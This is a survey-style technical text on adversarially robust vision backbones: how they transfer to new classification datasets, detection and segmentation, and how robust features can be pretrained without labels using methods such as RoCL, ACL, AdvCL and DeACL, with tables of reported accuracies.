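In *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained networks without any attacks on ImageNet images that they had blurred, or shrunk and then enlarged. Transfer to CIFAR-10 with a frozen backbone improved by their measure, although robustness on ImageNet fell.

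Their measure is the gain in target accuracy minus the gain in source accuracy, both relative to a standard network, so a network can score higher by getting worse at the source task. Salman's frozen ResNet-18 at a budget of 3 gained 15.68 points on CIFAR-10 and lost 16.67 on ImageNet, so it would score 32.35, more than half of it from the ImageNet loss. Xu and colleagues do report that simple regularization sometimes gave higher absolute accuracy on the target than either standard or adversarial training.

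Regularization here means restricting which functions the backbone can learn. Xu and colleagues prove that a tighter restriction lowers an upper bound on the difference between target loss and source loss, and they argue that adversarial training helps transfer because it acts as a regularizer. The bound doesn't guarantee a low target loss, since a tight restriction can raise the source loss.

They also argue that robustness is neither necessary nor sufficient for good transfer. If the ordinary images for both tasks lie on a thin surface in the space of all possible images, and attacks move them off it, then the network's behaviour off the surface affects its robust accuracy but not its clean accuracy on either task. In one experiment, they varied the size of the last layer's weights during source training, and relative transfer improved as robustness fell, with a correlation of about −0.9.

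### Gains with few images

The number of target images also matters. In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned 14,400 networks from four ImageNet ResNet-50s, one with standard training and three with adversarial training. The table compares the standard network with the one trained at an L2 budget of 3, after clean fine-tuning of the head and the last three blocks. Accuracies are in per cent, with the standard network's first.

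| Target dataset | 400 images | 3,200 images | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 66.84 / 71.65 | 83.77 / 87.56 | 95.36 / 95.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.57 / 21.74 | 51.46 / 56.91 | 78.49 / 79.24 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 37.30 / 61.97 | 74.31 / 85.55 | 95.33 / 96.02 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 52.45 / 71.65 | 81.42 / 89.68 | 98.07 / 98.35 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 78.80 / 82.09 | 87.97 / 89.43 | 94.51 / 94.72 |
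| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 88.09 / 94.28 | 96.40 / 98.13 | 99.19 / 99.42 |

With 400 SVHN images, the robust backbone was about as accurate as the standard one with 1,600. With the full training set, its advantage was less than one point on every dataset, and training from scratch beat both backbones on SVHN, KMNIST and MNIST. The robust backbone therefore mostly helps people with little data.

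Utrera and colleagues also report that robust backbones learn faster. With 3,200 images, the robust backbone was ahead on all six datasets after both 11 and 21 epochs. It also finished ahead, so the early lead could come from faster learning or from better features, but someone who has to stop early would benefit either way. Fine-tuning takes the same compute per epoch for both backbones.

A source network trained with one attack step transferred almost as well as one trained with 20, and took less computation to train. Adding random noise during training also improved transfer over standard training, though less than adversarial training did. The noise result supports Xu's view that robustness isn't the only way to improve transfer.

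The best budget again depended on the target dataset. On SVHN, with 3,200 images, the network trained at an L∞ budget of 8/255 was more accurate than the one trained at 4/255 (84.40% against 81.57%), but on CIFAR-10 it was less accurate (85.07% against 87.34%). Utrera and colleagues therefore recommend a smaller budget for CIFAR, whereas Salman's group found that CIFAR needed a larger one than most datasets. These findings are compatible because Utrera's group compared CIFAR mainly with digits and characters, which can be recognized with less fine detail, while Salman's group compared it with birds, cars and other detailed photographs.

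### Shape and texture

Utrera and colleagues think robust networks transfer better because they rely more on shape than on texture. Their evidence includes tests on Stylized ImageNet, where objects keep their shapes but have the textures of paintings. Without further training, the robust network classified 20.1% of these images correctly and the standard one 11.4%. Fine-tuning raised these figures to 64.2% and 36.1%. The robust network was also 4.6 points more accurate on both the blurred and the low-resolution versions of Caltech-101.

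But reduced reliance on texture can't be the whole explanation. Salman and colleagues tested backbones trained on Stylized ImageNet, which learn to ignore texture without adversarial training. They found that adversarially trained backbones transferred better to every dataset they compared.

Utrera's group also estimated which training image most influenced each CIFAR-10 prediction. That image belonged to the same class as the test image 78.6% of the time for the robust network and 55.1% for the standard one, although the networks' accuracies differed by only about four points. They see this as a sign that robust networks learn from similar examples, as people do. Whether robust networks are human-like more generally is disputed. A 2026 study of 21 robust ImageNet classifiers is titled *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*.

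### Why did Shafahi's group find a loss?

Shafahi and colleagues found that a frozen robust ImageNet backbone was about 2 points less accurate than a frozen standard one on clean CIFAR-10 images and 4 points less accurate on CIFAR-100. Utrera and colleagues suggest that the norm and budget were responsible, because Shafahi's group used an L∞ budget of 5/255, while Utrera's group used an L2 budget of 3.

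That doesn't seem to be enough. Utrera's network trained at an L∞ budget of 4/255 also beat the standard one on the full CIFAR datasets, though by only 0.2 and 1.0 points. Salman and colleagues found a much larger gain on CIFAR-10 with a frozen ResNet-50, from 78.16% with standard training to 93.35% at 4/255 and 93.68% at 8/255. Shafahi's budget lies between 4/255 and 8/255.

The two papers' accuracies differ more for standard backbones than for robust ones. On CIFAR-10, Shafahi's frozen standard ResNet-50 reached 90.49%, about 12 points above Salman's, while the robust one reached 88.33%, about 5 points below Salman's. Differences in how the groups trained the heads could explain much of this. Salman's group froze the backbone's weights but not its batch normalization statistics, and trained on randomly cropped and enlarged images. The groups also trained their robust backbones differently,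 Shafahi's with the "free" method and Salman's with three-step PGD. Neither paper isolates the effects of these differences. Training heads on both groups' backbones with the same procedure would show whether the benefit of robust backbones depends on a weak standard baseline.

Shafahi's transfers between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are easier to reconcile with the other results. The robust backbone lost 8 to 11 points of accuracy, but the source and target images had the same resolution, so tolerance of blur was no advantage. Adversarial training with an L∞ budget of 8/255 had also cut the CIFAR-100 network's accuracy on its own task by 19 points, so it had weaker features to transfer.

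### Transformers and large pretrained encoders

The evidence on newer backbones is less favourable, but it comes from different kinds of tests. Most of it concerns CLIP, which can classify images without a new head by comparing them with written class names. Researchers usually make CLIP robust by fine-tuning it on attacked images after standard pretraining.

*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) tested CLIP models with robust image and text encoders on 13 image datasets and found that the models lost some clean accuracy. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), which uses a vision transformer version of CLIP, also describes a trade-off with clean accuracy. It reduced the loss by training on attacked web images with their captions, as in CLIP's original training, instead of on a labelled set of classes. An earlier method that uses no labels had the best clean accuracy of the methods compared.

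*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) found that adversarial fine-tuning made CLIP's image encoder much less sensitive to slight pixel changes. This may explain the loss, since it could hurt accuracy on tasks that need fine detail, as a large budget did on Birdsnap. But these studies don't repeat Salman's comparison, because they use CLIP without training a new head on the target images. A new head might recover some of the lost accuracy, so we still don't know from these studies whether robust transformers transfer better or worse with one.

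*A Guide to Robust Generalization* includes transformers with new heads. After five epochs of adversarial fine-tuning, robust convolutional backbones ranked in the top four places, while a robust ViT-B ranked no higher than 23rd. But that ranking doesn't measure clean accuracy separately.

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) found that robust CLIP encoders were significantly better than the original encoders at choosing which of two images people would consider more similar to a third, even without attacks. Adversarial training usually reduces clean performance, as the paper notes. It may help here because people also ignore tiny pixel differences when they compare images.

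## Does robustness carry over to object detection and segmentation?

A robust backbone makes object detectors and segmentation models harder to attack, at least when engineers also use adversarial training on the new task. Researchers have hardly tested how much robustness remains after training on clean images alone. Yamada and Otani's negative result in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2022) comes entirely from tests with ordinary image damage such as noise and blur, although people often cite it as evidence about attacks.

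### Why these tasks are a harder test

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and names it. A semantic segmentation model gives every pixel a label, such as "road" or "cat". Both add far more weights to the backbone than a classifier does. For example, the detector Faster R-CNN has 17.7 million weights in its added modules and 27.6 million in its backbone (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023, *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*), while a linear head for 100 classes has about 0.2 million. The guarantees for linear heads don't cover these larger modules. Engineers also normally fine-tune the whole network for these tasks, which can erase a backbone's robustness if the training images are clean.

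The scores are different too. For detection, this section mostly uses AP50, which measures how well a detector finds objects while avoiding false detections. A detection counts only if the label is right and the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least half the area they cover together. For segmentation, the usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). If a cat covers 80 pixels and a model labels 80 pixels "cat", 60 of them correctly, the two regions together cover 100 pixels and the score for that class is 60%. mIoU is the average of these scores over all classes. Pixel accuracy is less informative, because a model can do well on it by labelling nearly everything as background.

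Segmentation models are also harder to attack properly, because an attacker has to change the labels of 100,000 pixels or more at once. Weak tests can therefore easily overstate their robustness. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) shows that much of a PGD attack using the usual cross-entropy loss goes toward pixels the model already misclassifies. With two classes, a pixel whose correct label has a probability of 0.01 influences the attack about 2.5 times as much as one at 0.6, although only the second is still classified correctly.

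Their attack, SEA, uses three losses that ignore pixels the model already misclassifies or give them less weight. It runs 300 steps with each loss, starting at twice the permitted perturbation size and then reducing it, and combines the most damaging results. At a perturbation size of 12/255, one robust model had 45.3% pixel accuracy under an earlier attack designed for segmentation and 28.1% under SEA.

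### Image damage is not an attack

Yamada and Otani used 15 kinds of synthetic image corruption in four groups: noise, blur, weather effects and digital effects. They chose corruptions because the same ones can be applied to ImageNet and to detection and segmentation images. Corruptions don't depend on the model, whereas an attacker searches for the small change that a particular model handles worst.

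One study compared an ordinary ResNet-50, two ResNet-50s trained on altered images to resist corruptions (ANT and DeepAug+), and a small Swin transformer with no such training. It measured how much of its clean-image score each network lost on corrupted images. With frozen backbones, the corruption-trained networks kept much of their advantage. Under noise, the ordinary network lost 36.1% of its detection score on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, while DeepAug+ lost 16.4%. On ADE20K, a segmentation dataset, the losses were 49.0% and 20.1%.

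After full fine-tuning, DeepAug+ and ANT still lost less performance than the ordinary ResNet-50 on both detection and segmentation. The Swin transformer lost the least, although DeepAug+ had been the most robust on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary ResNet-50 was the most robust. Yamada and Otani conclude that architecture contributes more to transferable robustness than special training does, because fine-tuning can overwrite the weights but not the architecture. However, they compared only two architectures and used different fine-tuning settings for each in detection and segmentation, so the architecture may not explain the whole difference.

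The conclusion doesn't extend to attacks. In *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), 40 steps of PGD at only 2/255 reduced the ADE20K mIoU of SegFormer, a segmentation transformer with standard training, to 3.8%. The ordinary vision transformer that Croce and colleagues tested had 81.2% accuracy on clean ImageNet images and 0.0% under attack at 4/255. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) shows the same contrast within a single system. Classification and segmentation heads on a frozen DINOv2 backbone coped well with blurring and JPEG compression but not with attacks that changed pixel values by about 2.5 on the 0–255 scale.

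One part of the 2022 paper, "Adversarially-trained Networks do not Transfer Robustness to Downstream Tasks", does use adversarially trained backbones. Yamada and Otani took four of Salman's ResNet-50s, trained at L2 budgets from 0.1 to 5, and fully fine-tuned them for COCO detection and ADE20K segmentation. They again tested the models only on corruptions, so the heading's claim doesn't cover robustness to attack.

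The heading seems too strong even for corruptions. On ImageNet, the network trained at the smallest budget lost the least accuracy to corruptions, but after fine-tuning it lost the most on both new tasks. Networks trained at larger budgets lost less on those tasks but started from lower clean scores. The ImageNet ranking therefore didn't carry over, but this isn't evidence that stronger adversarial training made the new models lose more.

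Relative losses can also mislead. In another of their experiments, training on altered COCO images reduced the relative loss from 22.3% to 21.2%, but only because the clean score fell even more than the score on corrupted images, which dropped from 28.3 to 24.8.

### Robust backbones in object detectors

Li and colleagues did test detectors under attack. They started from a ResNet-50 that Salman's group had adversarially trained on ImageNet, added detection modules, and fine-tuned the whole detector on attacked images from the target dataset. To protect the backbone's robustness, they trained it at a tenth of the other modules' learning rate. The table gives AP50 on clean images and under a 20-step PGD attack on the detector's classification loss. The L∞ budget was 8/255 for PASCAL VOC, which has 20 object classes, and 4/255 for COCO.

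| Detector and dataset | Standard backbone, clean training | Standard backbone, adversarial training | Robust backbone, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 80.4 / 0.1 | 58.5 / 19.0 | 69.7 / 32.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 62.2 / 0.1 | 41.2 / 18.6 | 49.3 / 25.5 |
| FCOS, COCO | 60.9 / 1.4 | 35.6 / 17.7 | 46.6 / 25.2 |
| DN-DETR, COCO | 61.9 / 0.2 | 44.8 / 18.4 | 49.1 / 27.7 |

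The robust backbone improved both scores for every detector, although the three designs work quite differently. Some of the gain on VOC comes from the new recipe's other changes, to the optimizer and the backbone's learning rate. At the full learning rate, switching from a standard to a robust backbone raised AP50 under attack from 19.0 to 29.0 with the old optimizer, but only from 20.0 to 21.2 with the new one. So even adversarial fine-tuning can lose most of the benefit of a robust backbone if it changes the weights too quickly.

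Longer adversarial training didn't make up for a standard backbone. Li and colleagues trained a detector with a standard backbone on VOC for ten times as long, and its robustness levelled off well below that of the detector with a robust backbone.

The quality of the adversarial pretraining also mattered. Two sets of adversarially pretrained ConvNeXt-T weights had 44.4% and 48.8% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack. After the same adversarial training on COCO, Faster R-CNN reached 29.8 AP50 under attack with the first set and 32.4 with the second. This is good evidence that the pretraining itself contributes, since the architecture and the training on COCO were the same.

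They suggest the backbone matters so much because perturbations grow as they pass through a network, so suppressing them early helps. They tested this with a classifier on 100 ImageNet classes, adversarially training one half of a pretrained ResNet-50 while freezing the other. Accuracy under PGD-20 at 4/255 was 38.56% when they trained the half nearer the input and 9.88% when they trained the half nearer the output.

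Later work has started from robust backbones. *PBCAT* (2025) trains detectors to withstand physical attacks such as adversarial patches, starting from the same group's ResNet-50. It describes adversarially pretrained backbones as a requirement for successful adversarial training. That is too strong, since detectors with standard backbones gained some robustness in the table above.

### Robust backbones in segmentation

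Croce and colleagues ran a similar comparison for segmentation. They started from standard or robust ImageNet backbones, added a randomly initialized segmentation module, and trained the whole model on attacked images at an L∞ budget of 4/255. They used two segmentation models, UPerNet with a ConvNeXt-T backbone and Segmenter with a small vision transformer. The table gives mIoU in per cent on clean images, then under the SEA attack at 4/255.

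| Model and dataset | Attack steps in training | Standard backbone | Robust backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, VOC | 2 | 77.4 / 0.1 | 75.9 / 60.8 |
| UPerNet, VOC | 5 | 73.1 / 59.0 | 75.2 / 64.9 |
| UPerNet, ADE20K | 2 | 36.4 / 0.0 | 34.7 / 15.1 |
| UPerNet, ADE20K | 5 | 26.1 / 12.8 | 31.7 / 17.2 |
| Segmenter, ADE20K | 5 | 26.8 / 11.1 | 28.7 / 14.9 |

When training used five attack steps, the robust backbone added about 4 to 6 points under attack and also improved the clean score. With two steps, only the model with the robust backbone gained any robustness. The two-step VOC model with a standard backbone had a clean score of 77.4%, almost the same as the 77.2% of a model trained without attacks, so it had probably learned very little from the weak training attacks.

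On VOC, however, training for longer than the table's 50 epochs closed the gap. After 300 epochs with five attack steps, the model with a standard backbone reached 75.5% on clean images and 64.8% under SEA, practically the same as the robust backbone's 75.2% and 64.9% after 50. The main benefit of a robust backbone here is therefore that it cuts training time by a factor of six, not counting the pretraining of the backbone itself, which Croce's group downloaded. Li's detectors with standard backbones, by contrast, never caught up.

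### How much robustness comes from the backbone alone?

In both sets of experiments, every model with a robust backbone was also adversarially trained on the target task, so the results show only how much starting from a robust backbone helps that training. No published study appears to have started from a strongly robust backbone, trained a detector or segmentation model only on clean images, and then attacked it.

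Li and colleagues came closest in detection. When they froze the robust backbone and trained only the added modules, AP50 on VOC was 64.5 on clean images and 30.0 under attack, not far below the 69.7 and 32.2 from fine-tuning everything. The backbone therefore didn't need training on attacked detection images to be useful. But the added modules were trained on attacked images, and they have so many weights that they may have supplied much of the robustness.

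The nearest test for segmentation is in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024). It used backbones trained on unlabelled images and then trained further with a method called DeACL to make them robust. The further training reduced the damage from an attack designed to change the backbone's features, but an attack on the segmentation output still succeeded. This result is discouraging, though it may be due more to these backbones than to segmentation. Most of them also failed against PGD when the new task was classification with a linear head, so they had little robustness to pass on.

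*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* reports attacks on COCO detectors with frozen backbones that had only standard pretraining. Averaged over seven attacks, the detection score fell by 50% to 67%. The detector whose backbone was pretrained on labels had the largest fall, from 37.0 to 12.3. The scores under attack are still much higher than the near-zero scores of Li's standard detectors, so the attacks were probably milder. Repeating the test with adversarially trained backbones would come close to isolating the robustness a detector inherits from its backbone.

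There is even less evidence for depth estimation, where a model predicts the distance to each point in an image. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) tested a DINOv2 backbone with a one-layer depth head and found that simulated frost increased the root mean squared error by 0.12. This test also used corruption, and the backbone was not adversarially trained.

*Robust SAM* (2025) trains the segmentation model itself on adversarial examples instead of relying on a robust backbone. It adapts the Segment Anything Model, a widely used segmentation system, by adjusting only 512 singular values, numbers that set how strongly a weight matrix acts in particular directions. It changes so few because full adversarial training of such a large model takes a lot of compute and can make it lose what it has learned. The method substantially improves robustness while largely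 preserving the original segmentation quality.

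## Can a robust backbone be trained without labels?

A network can learn robust features from attacked images that have no class labels. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a linear head trained on clean images is slightly more robust on the best of these backbones than on a backbone adversarially trained with labels. The head still needs labelled images, but a few hundred can be enough.

Training without labels doesn't by itself make a backbone robust. In *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using SimCLR, without adversarial examples. With a linear head, it had 91.25% clean accuracy and 0.63% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8/255. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* cites evidence that DINO, another label-free method, gave no more protection against attacks than supervised training. In *Adversarial Robustness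 of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, the MoCoV3 backbone was more robust than other backbones without adversarial training, but attacks made separately for each image still reduced its performance by 54% on ImageNet and by 56% with linear heads on new tasks.

### How contrastive learning works

Most label-free robust methods build on contrastive learning, and usually on SimCLR. For each image in a batch, the trainer makes two views by cropping, flipping and recolouring it at random. The backbone turns each view into features, and a small extra network called the projector turns the features into a vector z. The aim is for the two views of an image to have similar vectors, and for different images to have different ones. For a view a whose partner is b, the loss is

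$$\ell_{\text{con}}(a,b)=-\log\frac{e^{s(z_a,z_b)/\tau}}{e^{s(z_a,z_b)/\tau}+\sum_i e^{s(z_a,z_i)/\tau}}$$

The function s is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The sum runs over the negatives, which are views of the other images in the batch. The temperature τ controls how much a difference in similarity matters.

Suppose τ is 0.5, the similarity between the two views is 0.9, and there are two negatives, each with a similarity of 0.1. The fraction is then 0.71 and the loss is 0.34. Without the negatives, the network could minimise the loss by giving every image the same useless features.

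### Attacking an image that has no label

An ordinary attack increases the loss for the correct label. Kim and her co-authors instead increase the contrastive loss, so the attacker tries to make the network mistake one image for another:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell_{\text{con}}\big(t(x)+\delta,\ t'(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here t(x) and t′(x) are the two random views, and θ now includes the projector's weights. In the example above, suppose the attack lowers the similarity between the views from 0.9 to 0.3 and raises the similarity to one negative from 0.1 to 0.7. The loss rises from 0.34 to 1.36, and the attacked view is closer to a different image than to the other view of its own image.

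One training step of their method, RoCL, goes as follows:

1. The trainer makes the two views of every image in the batch.
2. Starting from t(x), PGD finds a perturbation that increases the contrastive loss.
3. The trainer computes a contrastive loss in which t(x) has two partners, t′(x) and its own attacked copy. A second term compares the attacked copy with t′(x) directly.
4. The trainer updates the backbone and projector, then discards the attacked copies.

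After training, the engineer replaces the projector with a head for the new task. With a linear head trained on clean images, RoCL's ResNet-18 had 83.71% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 40.27% under PGD-20, compared with 81.63% and 44.50% for supervised adversarial training.

The attack's loss function can greatly affect robust accuracy, which fell to 9.30% when the attack only reduced the cosine similarity between the views. An attack that increased the squared distance between them worked almost as well as the contrastive one (40.12%), so the attack itself doesn't seem to require negative examples.

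### Separate branches, new views and pseudo-labels

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, developed a similar method, ACL, at about the same time. They tried attacking both views, attacking only one, and combining a clean pair with an attacked pair. The combination worked best. Its loss is the sum of the contrastive losses for the two pairs, weighted equally.

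ACL passes the clean and attacked pairs through the same backbone weights but separate batch normalization layers. Clean and attacked images produce activations with different statistics, and normalizing them together lowers both clean and robust accuracy. For the new task, ACL keeps the normalization layers used for the attacked pairs because they give higher robustness.

Jiang and his co-authors then fine-tuned the whole ResNet-18 on attacked, labelled images. Starting from ACL weights instead of random ones raised PGD accuracy from 49.36% to 52.82% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.07% to 28.33% on CIFAR-100. With a much larger Wide ResNet, the gain on CIFAR-10 was only 1.26 points.

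ACL helped far more when labels were scarce. With labels for 1% of CIFAR-10, the researchers trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, used it to guess labels for the rest, and then trained adversarially on all the images. With ACL pretraining, this method reached 50.67% robust accuracy, while an earlier method that used guessed labels without pretraining reached 30.46%.

AdvCL, from Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, makes three changes:

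- It attacks the original image instead of a randomly altered view. SimCLR's views can be small, heavily recoloured crops, whereas a real attacker changes the full image.
- It adds a view containing only the image's high-frequency content, meaning fine detail such as edges and texture. Attackers often concentrate their changes there.
- It groups the training images into clusters and uses each image's cluster number as a pseudo-label for an additional adversarial classification loss. The clusters come from the features of a SimCLR network trained on ImageNet.

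The first change had the largest effect. With a clean linear head on CIFAR-10, the versions that attacked altered views scored 42% to 44% under PGD-20. Attacking the original image raised this to 50.19%, and the high-frequency view added only 0.26 points. Removing the pseudo-labels from the full method lowered robust accuracy by 1.56 points and clean accuracy by 3.12.

AdvCL used more data than the methods it was compared with, because the ImageNet network was trained on over a million other photographs. The extra data probably gave it little advantage, since with ten clusters, pseudo-labels from a SimCLR network trained only on CIFAR-10 gave 50.10% robust accuracy, compared with 50.12% for those from the ImageNet network. The final version combines pseudo-labels from five clusterings, with between 2 and 500 clusters, so AdvCL can be used without knowing how many classes the dataset has.

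### Learning to match another network's features

Contrastive learning usually needs large batches to supply enough negatives. Gowal, Huang and colleagues (2021) introduced BYORL, which needs no negatives, in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Robustness for the Low-Label, High-Data Regime*. BYORL trains one network to predict a second network's output for a different view of the same image. The second network's weights are a slowly changing average of the first's, which helps prevent the features from becoming identical for every image. The attack perturbs the first network's view to make the first network's prediction match the second network's output as poorly as possible.

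BYORL was very sensitive to weak attacks during training. With five PGD steps, its CIFAR-10 backbone supported 85.26% clean accuracy but only 1.05% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy rose to 37.88% with ten steps and 43.41% with 40. Gowal and colleagues attribute the failure at five steps to gradient masking, in which the network learns to make its gradients unhelpful to the attack without becoming robust. ACL and AdvCL also train with only five steps but don't fail this way, so the problem may be specific to BYORL's set-up.

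Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness*, split the problem into two stages. Their method, DeACL, first trains an ordinary SimCLR network without attacks. This network then serves as a fixed teacher for a second network, the student, which learns by adversarial training. The student's loss is

$$D\big(f(x),\,z_{\text{teacher}}(x)\big)+2\,D\big(f(x_{\text{adv}}),\,f(x)\big)$$

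where f gives the student's features and D is smallest when two feature vectors point the same way. The first term makes the student's features for a clean image match the teacher's. The second makes its features for the attacked image match those for the clean one. The teacher's features do the job of labels, so the attacker perturbs the image to move the student's features as far as possible from them.

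Separating label-free learning from adversarial training saves a lot of computation. Suppose label-free learning needs ten times as many passes through the data as supervised training, and the attack makes each pass seven times slower. Doing both at once then takes about 70 times as much compute as standard supervised training, while doing one after the other takes about 17 times as much. On CIFAR-10, DeACL, which separates the two, took 0.45 GPU-days, compared with 2.65 for ACL, 3.18 for RoCL and 12.60 for AdvCL. Using only a selected subset of the images for adversarial contrastive training also reduces computation.

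The split also lets the adversarial stage use the settings that work best for supervised adversarial training, which differ a lot from SimCLR's. SimCLR usually needs strong random alterations of the images. When Zhang and his co-authors applied these to both clean and attacked images in the second stage, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 45.31% to 6.93%. Adding a contrastive term to that stage lowered accuracy from 45.31% to 34.18%. So contrastive learning seems useful for producing the teacher's features but harmful when the network is learning to resist attacks.

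DeACL can also make an existing backbone more robust, because its teacher can be any pretrained encoder. However, the weak results in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* suggest that DeACL's success on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to larger pretrained encoders. Label-free adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP also works by matching an existing network's features.

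### Three tests and their results

Researchers test these backbones in three ways:

- **Clean linear head:** they freeze the backbone and train a linear layer on unperturbed, labelled images.
- **Adversarially trained linear head:** they freeze the backbone and train the linear layer on attacked images.
- **Adversarial full fine-tuning:** they update the whole network on attacked, labelled images.

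Only evaluation with a linear head trained on clean images measures robustness that comes entirely from pretraining. Full adversarial fine-tuning mainly tests whether the backbone is a good starting point for more adversarial training. Fan and Zhang both leave out full fine-tuning on clean images because it doesn't preserve robustness.

The table combines results from Fan and colleagues and from Zhang and colleagues for ResNet-18 at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, both in per cent. AP-DPE is an earlier label-free method that uses hand-designed tasks instead of contrastive learning.

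| Pretraining | CIFAR-10, clean head | CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning | CIFAR-100, clean head | CIFAR-100, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial | 79.77 / 42.22 | 79.86 / 46.19 | 50.53 / 19.53 | 52.22 / 21.61 |
| AP-DPE | 78.30 / 16.07 | 81.19 / 48.13 | 47.91 / 4.17 | 55.27 / 22.53 |
| RoCL | 79.90 / 28.38 | 81.01 / 47.88 | 49.53 / 8.66 | 55.10 / 22.38 |
| ACL | 77.88 / 39.13 | 82.19 / 49.27 | 47.51 / 16.33 | 56.61 / 23.63 |
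| AdvCL | 80.85 / 42.57 | 83.62 / 49.77 | 48.34 / 19.78 | 56.77 / 24.72 |
| DeACL | 80.17 / 45.31 | 83.95 / 50.39 | 52.79 / 20.34 | 59.86 / 25.48 |

Zhang's paper gives 23.38% for RoCL with a clean head on CIFAR-10, while the other paper gives 28.38%. The rest of their RoCL figures for that test are identical, so one of these two is probably a misprint.

With clean heads, AdvCL is about even with supervised adversarial pretraining, and DeACL is ahead by 3.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 on CIFAR-100. But the supervised figures come from Fan's paper, and that network may not have been tuned as carefully as DeACL. Changing only the weight decay, the setting that shrinks the weights during training, lowered DeACL's accuracy under AutoAttack by more than ten points.

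Label-free methods look much better under PGD than under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, AdvCL leads supervised pretraining by 6.1 points under PGD-20 but by less than half a point under AutoAttack. Switching from PGD-20 to AutoAttack lowers accuracy by 2.2 points for the supervised backbone, 7.9 for AdvCL, 8.6 for DeACL and at least 11 for RoCL. Claims that label-free pretraining beats supervised pretraining therefore need checking if they rest on PGD alone.

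Kim and colleagues trained RoCL only against L∞ attacks, but its accuracy under L2 attacks with a budget of 0.5 was 63.82%, compared with 59.26% for supervised adversarial training. Doubling the L2 budget from 0.25 to 0.5 lowered the supervised network's accuracy by 13 points and RoCL's by less than three. According to Fan and colleagues, PGD's gradients may be misleading when a larger budget stops making the attack more successful. RoCL's apparent advantage against L2 attacks may therefore come partly from a failing attack.

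Backbones differ little in robust accuracy after full adversarial fine-tuning. AP-DPE reaches only 16.07% on CIFAR-10 with a head trained on clean images, but 48.13% after adversarial fine-tuning, more than the supervised backbone's 46.19%. A good result after such fine-tuning doesn't show that the backbone was robust to begin with.

*On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness* (2021) also found that label-free pretraining helps later adversarial training, compared with starting from random weights. But adding a label-free loss during the adversarial training did not improve robustness or accuracy. Kim's group did report a benefit from adding one when fine-tuning RoCL. Accuracy under PGD rose from 40.77% to 49.66% with ResNet-18, but by less than two points with ResNet-50.

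For the methods in the table, results for adversarially trained linear heads are available only under PGD. In Fan's tests, training the head on attacked images raised robust accuracy by 3.6 points for RoCL, 2.5 for ACL and 1.6 for AdvCL. In Kim's own tests, RoCL gained more, rising 7.4 points to 47.69%, which was higher than supervised adversarial training with ResNet-18. With ResNet-50, RoCL was slightly lower (45.33% against 46.76%).

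### Why robustness can be lost between unlike tasks

Fan and colleagues argue that robustness learned in label-free pretraining doesn't necessarily carry over to classification, because the task changes even if the images come from the same dataset. The backbone learns to tell individual images apart, while the head has to tell classes apart.

Contrastive learning pushes apart the features of two frog pictures just as it pushes apart those of a frog and a truck. After an attack, a frog picture's features may still be closest to those of its clean version, which satisfies the contrastive loss, but cross the boundary between frogs and trucks. In terms of the bound for linear heads, this happens when the perturbation moves the features only a short distance but the margin between the classes is even smaller.

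AdvCL's pseudo-labels are meant to correct this. Images in the same cluster often show similar things, so training the backbone to classify clusters under attack should leave wider margins between real classes. This explanation is consistent with the gain from adding pseudo-labels, and with the fact that AdvCL benefits only a little from an adversarially trained head.

The evidence is still fairly limited. The pseudo-labels raised clean accuracy twice as much as robust accuracy, so some of the robustness gain may come from features that are better for classification in general. Training the head on attacked images also raised the supervised backbone's robust accuracy by 2.4 points, about as much as it raised ACL's, even though the supervised backbone had already learned the classes in the test. A head trained on clean images can evidently lose some of the backbone's robustness even when the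 task hasn't changed. The mismatch probably explains RoCL's weakness better than it explains ACL's.

### Transfer to another dataset

In all the tests above, the backbone had already trained on attacked versions of the images that the head then learned to classify, so only the labels were new. Robustness transfers much less well to a different dataset. RoCL's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 40.27% after pretraining on CIFAR-10, but 18.62% after pretraining on CIFAR-100.

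That was still slightly better than the 17.70% Shafahi's group measured for supervised adversarial pretraining on CIFAR-100. In the other direction, from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, RoCL reached 15.33%, compared with 11.63% for the supervised backbone. RoCL also used a smaller network. But these are PGD results, and a lead of one to four points could easily disappear under AutoAttack, given how much RoCL's robust accuracy drops under that attack.

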